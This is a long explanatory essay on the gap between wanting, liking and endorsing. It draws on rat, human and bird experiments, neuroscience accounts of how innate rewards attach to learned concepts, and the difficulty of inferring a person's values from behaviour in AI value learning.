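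Control rats, whose neurons didn't respond to the light, touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. Many kicked bedding over it, as rats do with threats. The stimulated rats averaged five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at each shock as the controls did, but then went back to hover over the rod and sometimes chew it. When the researchers put a large block in the way, all five rats tested repeatedly climbed over it to reach the rod. In another chamber, rats poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied the rod.

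Pleasure from the laser doesn't seem to explain why the rats accepted the shocks. When they could switch on the laser by touching a metal spout, with no shock involved, only 7 of 29 did so often, and the laser didn't make rats approach a dummy rod that gave no shocks. Pain relief doesn't seem to explain it either. The stimulation may have dulled the pain slightly in a few rats, but in a different set-up, where a tone warned of a shock the rats couldn't avoid, it made them freeze for longer. The researchers think the laser amplified whatever significance the rod already had, and that something about the situation, perhaps the rats' control over the shocks, turned this into attraction.

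Nguyen and Berridge (2025) replicated the effect with more rats in *Wanting what hurts*. Stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a session, while controls took fewer than 2. Stimulating only the neurons with D1 receptors was enough to produce the effect. Pleasure from the laser doesn't seem to explain it. About 60% of the stimulated rats did work for the laser alone, which fits that explanation, but the rats that wouldn't work for it took nearly as many shocks as those that would.

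These rats seem to have been attracted to the rod itself, not to the pain it caused. They examined it closely and sometimes held a paw back, as if trying to avoid the shock, until they came too near. The attraction also depended on continued stimulation. When Nguyen and Berridge turned the laser off for a day, contacts fell to between a seventh and a quarter of their previous level, and when they turned it back on, most of the attraction returned.

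### Does behaviour change when its outcome loses its worth?

People often blame habit for what they do without liking it. Psychologists define habit more precisely, using the *outcome devaluation test* that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised for rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making the food nauseating. They give the rat the lever again but deliver no food, so that it can't learn anything new from pressing. If the rat presses less, it must know that pressing brings food and take into account how much it now wants food. Psychologists call this action *goal-directed*. If the rat presses as much as before, they call the action a habit. In the classic experiments, moderately trained rats pressed less, while extensively trained rats kept pressing.

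The father could face a similar test if his daughter told him that her phone was broken and she couldn't write until Friday. If he checked as often on Wednesday as he did before, his checking would no longer depend on the chance of news from her.

For several years, the only demonstration that long training turns people's actions into habits in this sense was a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues. They taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks, training one group for a day and the other for three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. Afterward, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

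de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to get such an effect and failed each time. In one attempt, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild shocks to their wrists, some after 6 practice trials and others after 99. The experimenters then visibly disconnected one of the shockers. Another version used loud noise, and another was a computer task in which some rewards stopped being worth anything. More practice didn't make people less sensitive to the change in any of them.

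The other two attempts copied Tricomi's task. Her effect was large, at 0.78, and a study with 16 people should detect an effect of that size four times out of five. De Wit and her colleagues ran their version in the Netherlands with 51 people. The three-day group had pressed more than 11,000 times on average before the test, but they still cut back on the snack they were full of. At the end, the experimenters asked people to respond only for the snack they preferred, with less than a second each time. Out of 27 chances, people responded about 22 times for the preferred snack and fewer than 3 times for the other. The instructions may have helped, since they reminded people each day that they didn't have to keep pressing.

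Two other teams have since failed to replicate Tricomi's result. Most people in both groups hadn't cut back after eating, so the teams concluded that a single day of the task was enough to create a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, since they might not have been completely full or might have planned to eat their winnings later. In a new experiment with 107 students, the team used money instead of food and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Extra training again made no difference, but this time most people stopped working for the devalued outcome. Those who carried on had often misunderstood the change. The team also reanalysed the two earlier data sets and found that people were more likely to appear to be acting out of habit if the snack had lost less of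 its appeal to them.

This makes Tricomi's result look doubtful, but it doesn't show that people lack habits. People revert to well-practised responses when they have to respond very quickly, but the same people respond correctly when they have a little longer. So people probably do have the habits but usually override them. Three days of practice in a laboratory is also very different from ten years of using a phone.

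Habit also can't explain everything that people do without liking it. As Terry Robinson and Berridge point out, someone addicted to heroin has to find money, find a seller and negotiate, often in new circumstances each day, which takes planning. An action can fail the devaluation test because the person has an unusually strong desire, so failing it doesn't by itself show that the action is a habit.

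### Mispredicted satisfaction

People can also want something because they wrongly expect to like it. Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson call this *miswanting*. With Elizabeth Dunn, they studied students whose university assigned them to halls of residence by lottery. The students expected to be much happier in some halls than in others, but a year later, those in the halls students had hoped for were about as happy as those in the halls they had dreaded. In another of their studies, junior professors expected that being refused a permanent post would make them less happy for years, but professors who had been refused one were not significantly less happy than those who had got one.

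Gilbert and Wilson give two main reasons. People picture the event and forget that the rest of their lives will carry on much as before. They also underestimate how good they are at making the best of things.

Researchers disagree about the size of the error. Linda Levine and her colleagues argued in 2012 that people asked to imagine losing an election predict how they would feel *about losing*, but researchers later ask them how happy they are in general. When both questions were explicitly about the event, people were fairly accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied that many studies without this ambiguity still find the bias. In a meta-analysis, Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling found a correlation of about 0.28 between how people expected to feel and how they actually felt. Forecasts are therefore somewhat informative about who will be happier, even if nearly everyone exaggerates.

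These errors in predicting happiness show that a motivation was misdirected only to the extent that the person wanted happiness. The professor may have wanted the post in order to do research, and if she doesn't get it she loses that research, even if she is perfectly cheerful.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

Like wanting and liking, what people endorse when they stop and think may be an unreliable guide to what they care about. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. People detected no more than about a quarter of these swaps, even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. When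 they missed the swap, they explained why they preferred the face they had turned down, sometimes mentioning features that only that face had. The researchers named the effect *choice blindness*.

People may not have had much of a preference between two strangers' faces, since the choice matters very little to anyone. But the researchers found the same thing with moral opinions. In 2012 they asked passers-by to fill in a questionnaire about moral principles and current controversies, then used a trick clipboard to reverse the wording of some statements. When asked to explain their answers, 53% of people argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. In other experiments, people who had defended a swapped face were more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again, so giving reasons for a preference can apparently help to create it.

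The effect depends on how people reflect. Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had decided. Participants noticed 80% of the swaps after this help and 33% without it. So the original experiments captured quick justifications given to a stranger. Endorsement after careful recollection may be much more stable, although most people never have such an interview about their choices.

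### Apps that people would rather use less

Phones are a good place to look for a gap between wanting and endorsement because they record exactly how long people use them. In an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, published in 2022 as *Digital Addiction*, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let some participants set daily time limits for their own apps. These participants had no financial reason to use the limits, but they cut their time on social media and similar apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. This suggests that they had been spending more time on those apps than they endorsed.

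Other participants were paid to cut back for three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less during that time, and still 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped. This suggests that use is habit-forming and that a break weakens the habit. Allcott and his colleagues used these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That is nearly twice the reduction the limits achieved, partly because people could get round the limits and partly because, according to the model, they underestimate their self-control problems. Training a recommender system on clicks would reward it for all of this use, including the part caused by self-control problems.

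The estimate leaves about two-thirds of use unexplained by self-control problems. People who stop altogether don't become much happier. In a 2025 study of about 35,000 users, Allcott, Gentzkow and many colleagues paid some of them to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 American election. Deactivating Facebook improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.04. An improvement of 0.06 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. If people had disliked what they were spending all that time on, stopping should have helped them more.

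Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues found a gap between what people want and what they endorse that has little to do with self-control. They asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks. In the 2023 version of the paper, the average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When asked about deactivating the accounts of everyone at their university, including their own, users were instead willing to pay an average of $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram. The researchers estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would be better off if the platform didn't exist.

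Each of these students would rather be on the platform than be the only one who isn't, but would also rather nobody used it than everybody did. These preferences are consistent, so the students needn't be confused or compelled. Someone who watched them scroll would learn the first preference but couldn't learn the second, because no student can choose for the whole university.

### How often does this happen?

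None of these experiments measures how common the separation is in ordinary life. The researchers destroyed nearly all of a rat's dopamine, wired its amygdala to a laser, or swapped photographs by sleight of hand because the best way to show that two processes are distinct is to find a case where they diverge. When experimenters gave people thousands of chances to form a habit and then made the outcome worthless, most people stopped. Separation is the exception even with drugs. According to Terry Robinson and Berridge, 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted, and under 4% of those who take prescription opioids for pain develop a problem with them.

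A 2012 study by Wilhelm Hofmann, Kathleen Vohs and Roy Baumeister came closer to a general figure. For a week, 205 adults in Germany carried devices that prompted them several times a day to report any desire they were having. They reported nearly 8,000 desires, a little under half of which conflicted to some degree with another of their goals. People tried to resist about 42% of their desires and gave in to about 17% of the ones they resisted. Together, these figures imply that people acted on roughly 7% of all their desires despite trying to resist them.

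That 7% is probably the clearest case of people wanting what they don't endorse. The share is small, but someone who has thirty desires a day would still give in to about two of them against their own wishes. The figure leaves out desires that people didn't think about at the time but should have resisted by their own standards. It also leaves out anything they do without noticing a desire, which may include most of the forty times a day that the father picks up his phone.

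## How does the brain attach motivation to things it has to learn about?

The rats in these experiments wanted sugar and salt, whose tastes reach the brain along nerves that lie in much the same place in every rat. Genes can therefore wire a sweet taste straight to a reward. The father's concern for his daughter can't be wired this way, because he had to learn who she is, and no gene could contain her face or name. Even concepts that nearly everyone acquires, such as death or friendship, come from experience, and different people may encode them in different brain cells. Yet the thought of his daughter in danger makes the father's heart race, so something must connect his learned concept of her to machinery he was born with.

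### No fixed address

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that genes can't directly attach motivation to things the brain has to learn about. He compared genes to an engineer who wants an AI system to value trees. The trained system will probably have a concept of a tree, but the engineer can't say in advance where in the network it will form, and so can't write a rule beforehand that uses it. Genes can build a circuit that responds to cute faces, because the circuit can attach to nerve fibres from the eye. Turner argued that they can't build one that fires when a person thinks about death, their family or cheating on a partner.

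He concluded that at least one of these must be true:

- The obstacle is surmountable. Natural selection got past it, and AI researchers could too.
- Natural selection got past it in a way that AI researchers can't copy.
- Genes can't directly reach most of the interesting concepts and events in a human mind.

Turner favoured the last. He considered whether concepts form in predictable places relative to one another, with shapes near edges and people a little further away. He objected that people born blind still care about others, even though their brains develop very differently. This evidence is weaker than he supposed. In 2020 N. Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and their colleagues scanned the brains of people born blind while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. Faces produced a stronger response than the other objects in roughly the same area that responds when sighted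 people see faces. An area is much larger than a cell, but genes may only need to get the connections roughly right.

Turner first put the chance that people have an innate circuit for detecting thoughts about other people below 4%. A conversation with another researcher, Richard Ngo, led him to put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events at about 8%. In August 2022 he lowered this to 3%, partly because of a 1950s argument that chicks' supposedly innate pecking develops from movements they make inside the egg. In October 2024 he raised it to 30% because of *gradient routing*, a way of training a neural network that confines what it learns from chosen data to a chosen part of the network. If brains do something similar, which Turner said was unclear, a concept could form where innate connections already lead. A tenfold rise after one result in machine learning suggests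 that his earlier estimates were low mostly because it was hard to think of a mechanism.

### Picking out a concept by examples

One critic of Turner's argument suggested that genes could specify a concept by examples instead of by its location in the brain. If genes encoded a few rough images of trees, a circuit in the mature brain could find the cell that responded most strongly to those images and connect to it. Genes might similarly specify death as whatever follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves others unable to act. The examples would only need to pick out the right concept from those the brain already had, not define its boundaries. This would explain why people disagree about unusual cases that the examples don't cover.

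Turner replied that such indirect schemes usually fail when people try them in AI systems, and that "illness" and "unable to act" are also learned concepts. Quintin Pope, who worked with him, added that children often have to be told that death is bad, and that anyone with plans has a reason to avoid dying. The critic agreed that fear of death might derive from other fears, but thought some of those fears could be innate in the same way.

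Another participant suggested a simpler mechanism for family, in which an innate face detector could store the face a child sees most in early life and link it to reward. Turner accepted that genes could do this, but said that it wouldn't locate the concept of family. It might not have to if the most familiar face nearly always belongs to a relative, because a child attached to that face would then usually be attached to a relative.

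### Crude cues that usually find the right object

Newly hatched geese become attached to their mother in much this way, through a process called *filial imprinting*. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies the brain for its bearing on AI safety, sketches how it might work in *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts* (2025). In his sketch, the genes specify when and where in the brain to learn, but not what the mother looks like. A simple visual system in the gosling's midbrain detects anything roughly mother-like. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, each detection trains a second circuit to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. Training then stops, and the second circuit keeps responding to that particular goose. Its output runs to a fixed place, so other innate circuits can use it to reward the gosling for staying close to her.

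Byrnes says he hasn't read deeply about imprinting, but experiments on chicks support his outline. In the 1980s Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn found that chicks raised in the dark preferred a stuffed hen to a jumbled one. The head and neck mattered most, and a stuffed polecat, a predator, attracted them about as well as a hen. Damage to one part of the forebrain prevented chicks from learning to prefer a particular object but left the general preference intact. The outline is probably too strict about when learning ends, since chicks can sometimes transfer their attachment to a new object.

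Parents may have a similar crude response to babies. Konrad Lorenz proposed in 1943 that a large head, round cheeks and big eyes prompt adults to care for a child. In 2009 Melanie Glocker and her colleagues altered photographs of babies to exaggerate or reduce these features. Students rated the babies with exaggerated features cuter and felt more inclined to look after them. As the features became more pronounced, 16 women without children who viewed the faces in a scanner showed more activity in the nucleus accumbens, the reward area studied in the sign-tracking rats.

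This response isn't specific to one's own child, so something else has to narrow it. For brothers and sisters, Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides found two likely cues in 2007, which usually accompany kinship but aren't kinship itself. Older siblings felt more protective if they had seen their mother caring for the younger one as a newborn. Younger siblings can't have seen this, and their feelings depended instead on how long the two had lived together.

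### When the cue finds something else

A cuckoo chick hatches in a reed warbler's nest, pushes out the other eggs, and gets its foster parents to feed it until it is several times their size. In the 1990s Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble found that the warblers adjust their feeding to the area of open mouths they see and the amount of begging they hear. A single cuckoo has a smaller mouth area than a whole brood, but it calls so fast that it sounds like many chicks. When the researchers put a blackbird or thrush chick in the nest instead, the warblers brought it less food, until a loudspeaker beside it played a cuckoo's calls.

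The chick of Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, a Japanese species, has patches of yellow skin under its wings that look like extra mouths. Its hosts sometimes try to put food into them. When Keita Tanaka and Keisuke Ueda dyed the patches black, the hosts brought less food.

Unlike goslings, which learn to recognise their mother, warblers don't learn to recognise their own chicks. In 1993, Arnon Lotem suggested that this is because a warbler that learned what its young look like from a first nest containing only a cuckoo would reject its own chicks in later years. Learning makes a motivation point more precisely at its object, but if the cue that guides learning is wrong, the motivation can stay pointed at the wrong object permanently.

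Some artificial cues trigger a stronger response than the natural ones they resemble. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck found that the chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. In Australia, male jewel beetles try to mate with brown beer bottles, which resemble very large females.

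People's fondness for puppies may draw on their response to babies' faces. By a crude biological standard that would be a misfire, but most owners endorse that fondness.

### Learning what sets off an innate reaction

Imprinting attaches a reaction to a sight, but people also react to things they only hear about or imagine. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) proposes a general mechanism. It divides the brain into a *steering subsystem* and a *learning subsystem*. Genes specify the circuits of the steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts out largely random and learns a world-model.

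On this account, fear of spiders starts with a brainstem circuit that triggers alarm in response to small scuttling shapes. The circuit is crude, so it also reacts to centipedes and misses spiders that keep still. A second circuit, a *short-term predictor*, receives signals from much of the world-model and learns which of them predict the alarm, as connections from helpful signals strengthen and the rest fade. Eventually the word "spider" makes the predictor fire, and its output sets off the alarm even with no spider in sight. The genes therefore need to specify only the alarm and its predictor, not where in the world-model the concept of a spider will be.

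A person might be thinking about their tax return when a spider runs past. Byrnes suggests that they don't develop a lasting dread of tax returns because the brainstem first pulls their attention to the spider, and the predictor learns only while they are attending to what they see.

Another person's happiness is harder to attach motivation to, because no sense organ detects it and the brain has to infer it. Byrnes thinks the brain represents other people's feelings partly with the same patterns as its own. Someone who sees a stranger punched in the stomach winces slightly, because the brain's pattern for "his stomach" overlaps with its pattern for "my stomach", which a predictor already links to wincing. In his fuller theory, innate detectors for faces and voices, along with predictors trained on them, signal that the person is thinking about somebody else. Attention then briefly leaves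 the person's own bodily sensations, so the steering subsystem can treat any feeling the cortex represents as belonging to the other person. It can reward pleasure in someone the person likes and do the reverse for an enemy, which would produce both compassion and spite.

If this is right, the father finds it rewarding to imagine his daughter laughing, whether or not a message has arrived. Cheerful lies could still mislead him, because the circuit responds to his estimate of how she feels.

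Byrnes considers the two subsystems, the innate detectors, and the predictors "rock-solid", feels fairly confident about the roles of attention and empathy, and calls the specific social circuits speculative. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic essay by a neuroscientist, collects evidence for the general design. A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which fits the idea that innate detail is concentrated there. Some cells in the mouse hypothalamus make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so even a tiny brain can train many predictors separately. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches a song the bird has memorised, so something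 learned can determine what is rewarding. These findings make the parts plausible, but nobody has traced a human social feeling through the whole circuit.

### Values built by reinforcement, or by talk

Turner and Pope's *shard theory* also assumes innate rewards and a brain that learns most of its circuits, but it doesn't specify how empathy develops. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a friend's smile, which triggers a reward. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. This creates a *shard*, an influence on decisions that activates in situations like those that formed it. As the brain's world-model improves, shards come to use its concepts. A baby who likes juice first learns to grab a pouch in front of it, then to look for one, and later to work out where one might be.

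Several shards can be active at once, and Turner and Pope describe them as bidding for different plans. This resembles an existing account of the lamprey, a primitive fish. Regions of its brain that specialise in actions such as fleeing or mating compete to control its muscles, and the region with the strongest signal gains control.

Shard theory explains the father's phone habit well, since he could acquire one shard for his daughter and another that activates whenever his phone is within reach. It explains less well how deciding to work leads him to put the phone in a drawer. *Shard theory is it true for humans* finds that the theory fits what psychologists know about conditioning but neglects this kind of top-down control, in which a goal determines what a person pays attention to.

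Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, gives a larger role to culture. He thinks human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which people absorb from what others say and do. Praise and blame then link concepts such as honesty to reward. Hunger and pain matter most when they are pressing, but people in rich countries are comfortable most of the time, and their innate rewards then give little guidance. They rely instead on their culture's ideas about what a person like them should do.

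Millidge argues that because reward generalises between related concepts, repeatedly mentioning two things together can make people who approve of one approve of the other. This would explain why opinions on logically unrelated political issues so often go together, and why propaganda works. It may also explain where the father got his idea of a happy life for his daughter, with a steady job and grandchildren. It explains less convincingly why he cares whether *she* has such a life. Eighteen-month-olds know few words for values, yet in 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 22 of 24 helped a stranger at least once without praise or reward, for instance by picking up a dropped object.

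### Distance from a goal

Outside a laboratory, no experimenter assigns rewards, so the brain must determine which outcomes count as rewarding. In 2019 Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield proposed that animals track their current state and a desired state on several dimensions, and that an outcome is good to the extent that it brings the two closer. Suppose someone is 3 units short of food. A 3-unit meal closes the gap, so it is worth 3. A second 3-unit meal takes them 3 units past the desired state, so it is worth −3.

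This theory explains why an outcome's worth changes with circumstances even when the person has learned nothing new. It works best for hunger and thirst, where the body can measure the distance to the goal. The father might have a goal for his daughter's happiness too, but the theory would still need to explain the original puzzle of how that goal came to be about her and how his brain estimates the distance to it.

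### Reward as evidence

In shard theory, reward changes what people want. John Wentworth and David Lorell suggest that it also works as evidence, from which people learn what their values are. People say things like "I thought I wanted that, but it was disappointing", which sounds like correcting a belief. Their example concerns escamoles, a Mexican dish:

1. Someone tries escamoles for the first time and enjoys them. The enjoyment is evidence that escamoles are good by that person's own values, so their estimate goes up.
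2. A companion tells them that escamoles are ant larvae. They picture the larvae squirming, feel disgusted, and lower their estimate.
3. Someone else says that escamoles are very healthy. They already believe that they value health, so they raise their estimate again, without any new pleasure.
4. They reflect that they would be disgusted by any insect in their mouth. The disgust therefore says little about their values, and they partly reverse the change they made in step 2, although they may still feel queasy.

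Statisticians call the last step *explaining away*. Suppose the person at first thinks it 30% likely that eating larvae goes against their values. If they would feel disgust 90% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it doesn't, feeling disgust raises the probability to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. But suppose an automatic aversion to insects makes disgust 95% likely if it does and 90% likely if it doesn't. Feeling disgust then raises the probability only to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.63), or 31%.

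The theory explains well how people come to endorse some of their reactions and not others. It doesn't explain why ant larvae are disgusting or why a daughter's laugh is pleasant, so it needs something like Byrnes's circuits to account for those reactions. Byrnes objected that learning *about* one's values implies a fact for the learning to converge on, and he doubts that there is one. Wentworth, answering a different question in the same discussion, left open whether there are real values behind all of a person's estimates. Some estimates may correspond to nothing, just as a person can have beliefs about where a dog is when there is no dog.

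### What heredity shows

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in October 2022 that shard theory attributes too much to experience. His evidence was about *heritability*, the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49%. Miller cited a figure of about 40% for political values and reported some heritability in religious belief, moral intuitions and food preferences. He also argued that if genes acted only through early wiring, they should matter less as people gained experience, whereas the heritability of many traits rises with age. Finally, he thought the inaccessibility argument would wrongly imply that genes can't build a spine, since they have no access to the finished spine either.

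Pope and Turner replied that they had never denied that values are heritable, and they roughly guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait. Their claim was about how genes influence values. Mathematical ability seems to be heritable, though presumably nobody has an innate circuit for algebra. Unlike a concept, a spine grows from cells in predictable places in the embryo.

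Byrnes explained the rise with age by arguing that people with similar innate rewards tend to end up with similar friends, jobs and opinions, but that this takes time and freedom. For example, a child whose temperament suits authoritarian politics can't adopt them before hearing of them. He also pointed out that someone may like five thousand particular things, from a river to a neighbour, without having a gene for each.

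These answers seem right, because heritability measures how much genes account for differences between people, and we can infer little from it about how a trait develops. Genes give people two arms, but the heritability of having two arms is low because most exceptions are due to accidents. Conversely, a heritable opinion may depend on a slightly stronger disgust response followed by thirty years of experience. The twin studies would refute the theory that values come from experience alone, but none of these researchers holds that theory. Miller's other complaint is stronger. Evolutionary psychologists ask what problem a motivation evolved to solve, and calling the motivation "learned" can discourage people from asking.

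### Do values pass through a bottleneck?

If innate circuits are much simpler than the desires they train, the desires might inherit some of that simplicity. Zarncke's *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (2026) argues that natural selection squeezed motivation through a few narrow channels, so that small genetic changes could adjust behaviour, and that an observer can learn people's values only because of this. The argument uses a formula that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004 for learning goals from demonstrations:

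m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ)

Here m is the number of demonstrations, k is the number of features the goals depend on, ε is the error allowed, δ is the chance of failure, and γ is the discount factor for later outcomes. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99 (looking about a hundred steps ahead), m is about 120 million for ten features and about 21 billion for a thousand.

However, the formula only gives a number of demonstrations that is enough. Fewer might also work, so it can't show that complicated values are unlearnable. A commenter on the post also objected that a simple reward function can produce complicated values, because what a person learns depends on a lifetime of complicated experience too. Zarncke proposes a useful test, in which an observer asks someone to choose between pairs of options. If values have about ten dimensions, the observer should learn little more after about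 150 questions. A positive result would be evidence that people's values have few dimensions, but it wouldn't show how their motivation gets attached to particular things.

### Telling the accounts apart

All these accounts combine innate rewards with learning, so ordinary behaviour rarely distinguishes them. Unusual cases are more helpful, such as the rats that rushed to the salt lever as soon as they lacked salt. They had never had a good experience with the lever, so reinforcement had not taught them to approach it. A simple version of shard theory predicts that they would stay away. Juechems and Summerfield's account predicts the change in behaviour, because the rats' distance from a goal had changed. Byrnes's account also predicts it, if a predictor had learned that the lever meant salt and an innate circuit determined whether salt was good.

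Another experiment bears on whether children help because they have been rewarded for helping. In 2012 Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, while an adult needed help. The pupils shrank about as much when someone else helped as when the child did, but stayed wide when nobody helped. The children seem to have wanted the adult to get help, not just to do the helping themselves. Byrnes's account predicts this more directly than shard theory does, although a shard that had generalised far enough could also produce it.

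Wentworth and Lorell's account implies that people discount a feeling once they know it has an irrelevant cause. Consistent with this, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported in 1983 that people were less satisfied with their lives on rainy days, unless the interviewer first drew their attention to the weather. But in 2017 Stevie Yap and colleagues ran nine experiments and found that mood had little effect on life satisfaction, so the 1983 result is weak support for the account.

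The most direct test of Byrnes's theory would be to silence the predictor cells in an animal. It should still react to the thing itself but no longer to reminders of it. Researchers could also look for the signal that somebody is present by tracing where the innate face detectors send their output, though it isn't certain that primates have such detectors. In 2008 Yoichi Sugita reported that monkeys raised without seeing a face still preferred looking at faces. After a month of seeing only human faces or only monkey faces, they preferred the kind they had seen, much as a gosling's general preference narrows to one goose. But Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and their colleagues reported in 2017 that monkeys they had raised in a similar way looked more at hands than at faces and lacked the brain areas that normally respond to faces. Without an innate face detector, a primate's attachment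 to its mother would have to start from some other cue, such as touch, smell or voice.

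## Can a person's values be worked out from their behaviour?

An observer can see what the father does, but not how his brain attaches his motivation to his daughter. AI researchers who want a system to learn people's values usually start from behaviour too, because there is plenty of it and few people could write their values down. Their main technique is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which scores each outcome, and the system learns to get a high score. In the inverse version, the system observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Here the reward function stands for what the person cares about, not for a signal in their brain.

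Some systems need only imitate people. A system that copies a driver has to predict what the driver would do, including the driver's mistakes. *What is ambitious value learning?* discusses the harder aim of learning what people care about well enough to achieve it better than they could. A system with this aim has to separate what people are trying to do from their mistakes.

Most methods assume that people usually choose what is better for them but sometimes make mistakes. Under this assumption, called *noisy rationality*, the probability of an action *a* is proportional to exp(βR(a)), where R(a) is the reward from the action and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost never make mistakes. When an action has later consequences, its expected return replaces R(a).

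### One habit, three explanations

Suppose a woman has most evenings free and either opens an app or calls a friend. She opens the app 90% of the time. Dividing one probability by the other gives

exp(β(R_app − R_friend)) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9,

so β(R_app − R_friend) = ln 9, or about 2.2. What this implies about her values depends on what the observer assumes about her choices.

| Assumption | Equation | What she values more |
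|---|---|---|
| She is noisily rational, with β = 1 | R_app − R_friend = 2.2 | The app, by 2.2 |
| As above, but a cue adds 3 units of pull to the app | R_app + 3 − R_friend = 2.2 | The friend, by 0.8 |
| She tends to choose what is worse for her, with β = −1 | −(R_app − R_friend) = 2.2 | The friend, by 2.2 |

All three explanations predict that she will open the app on 90% of evenings, so watching her for another thousand evenings wouldn't show which one is right. An assistant that accepted the first would put the app on her home screen, and one that accepted either of the others would hide it.

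Getting the size of β wrong does no harm in this example. With β = 2, the app would still be worth more, by 1.1 instead of 2.2. The harmful mistakes are getting the sign of β wrong and leaving out the cue. Hardly anyone would take β = −1 seriously, but the experiments on sign-tracking and phone use make it plausible that a cue influences behaviour.

The observer could test the cue's effect by turning off the app's notifications. If they were adding 3 units of pull, she should now call her friend on about 69% of evenings. But even if she did, someone could argue that she enjoys the app more than calling her friend and forgets about it without a reminder. An observer can fit a new observation by changing the account of either her values or her mistakes.

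### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general this problem is. It describes a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, biases and bad habits. In this setup, an observer knows the person's *policy* π (what the person would do in every situation) and wants to find a planner and reward function for which p(R) = π.

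Any reward function fits a person's behaviour π if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. If an assistant has no other information, then whatever it does, under some reward function it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall any assistant could have.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, adding 10 to every reward doesn't change what a rational person would do. This ambiguity is harmless because the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer sees the person in enough different environments. More environments can't help here, because the observer already knows what the person would do in all of them.

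When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Three absurd pairs turn out to be among the simplest that fit:

- **(p_π, 0)**: the woman values nothing, and her planner simply outputs whatever she does.
- **(p_g, R_π)**: whatever she does is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Her planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so she is perfectly rational and has never made a mistake.
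- **(−p_g, −R_π)**: whatever she does is worth −1 and everything else is worth 0. Her planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so she always does the worst thing she can.

The proof starts with the simplest pair that fits. A short program can run its planner on its reward function to get π, and another short program can turn π into any of the absurd pairs. So each absurd pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest one. A sensible pair is probably more complex, because it has to say which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. It would have to include details such as the fact that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible pairs are more complex but don't prove it.

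Even if the sensible pair were the simplest, a preference for simplicity couldn't distinguish someone's values from their exact opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives (−p, −R), which produces the same behaviour and needs only two extra minus signs. Complexity depends on the programming language, but inventing a language in which the right pair was a single character would require already knowing that pair.

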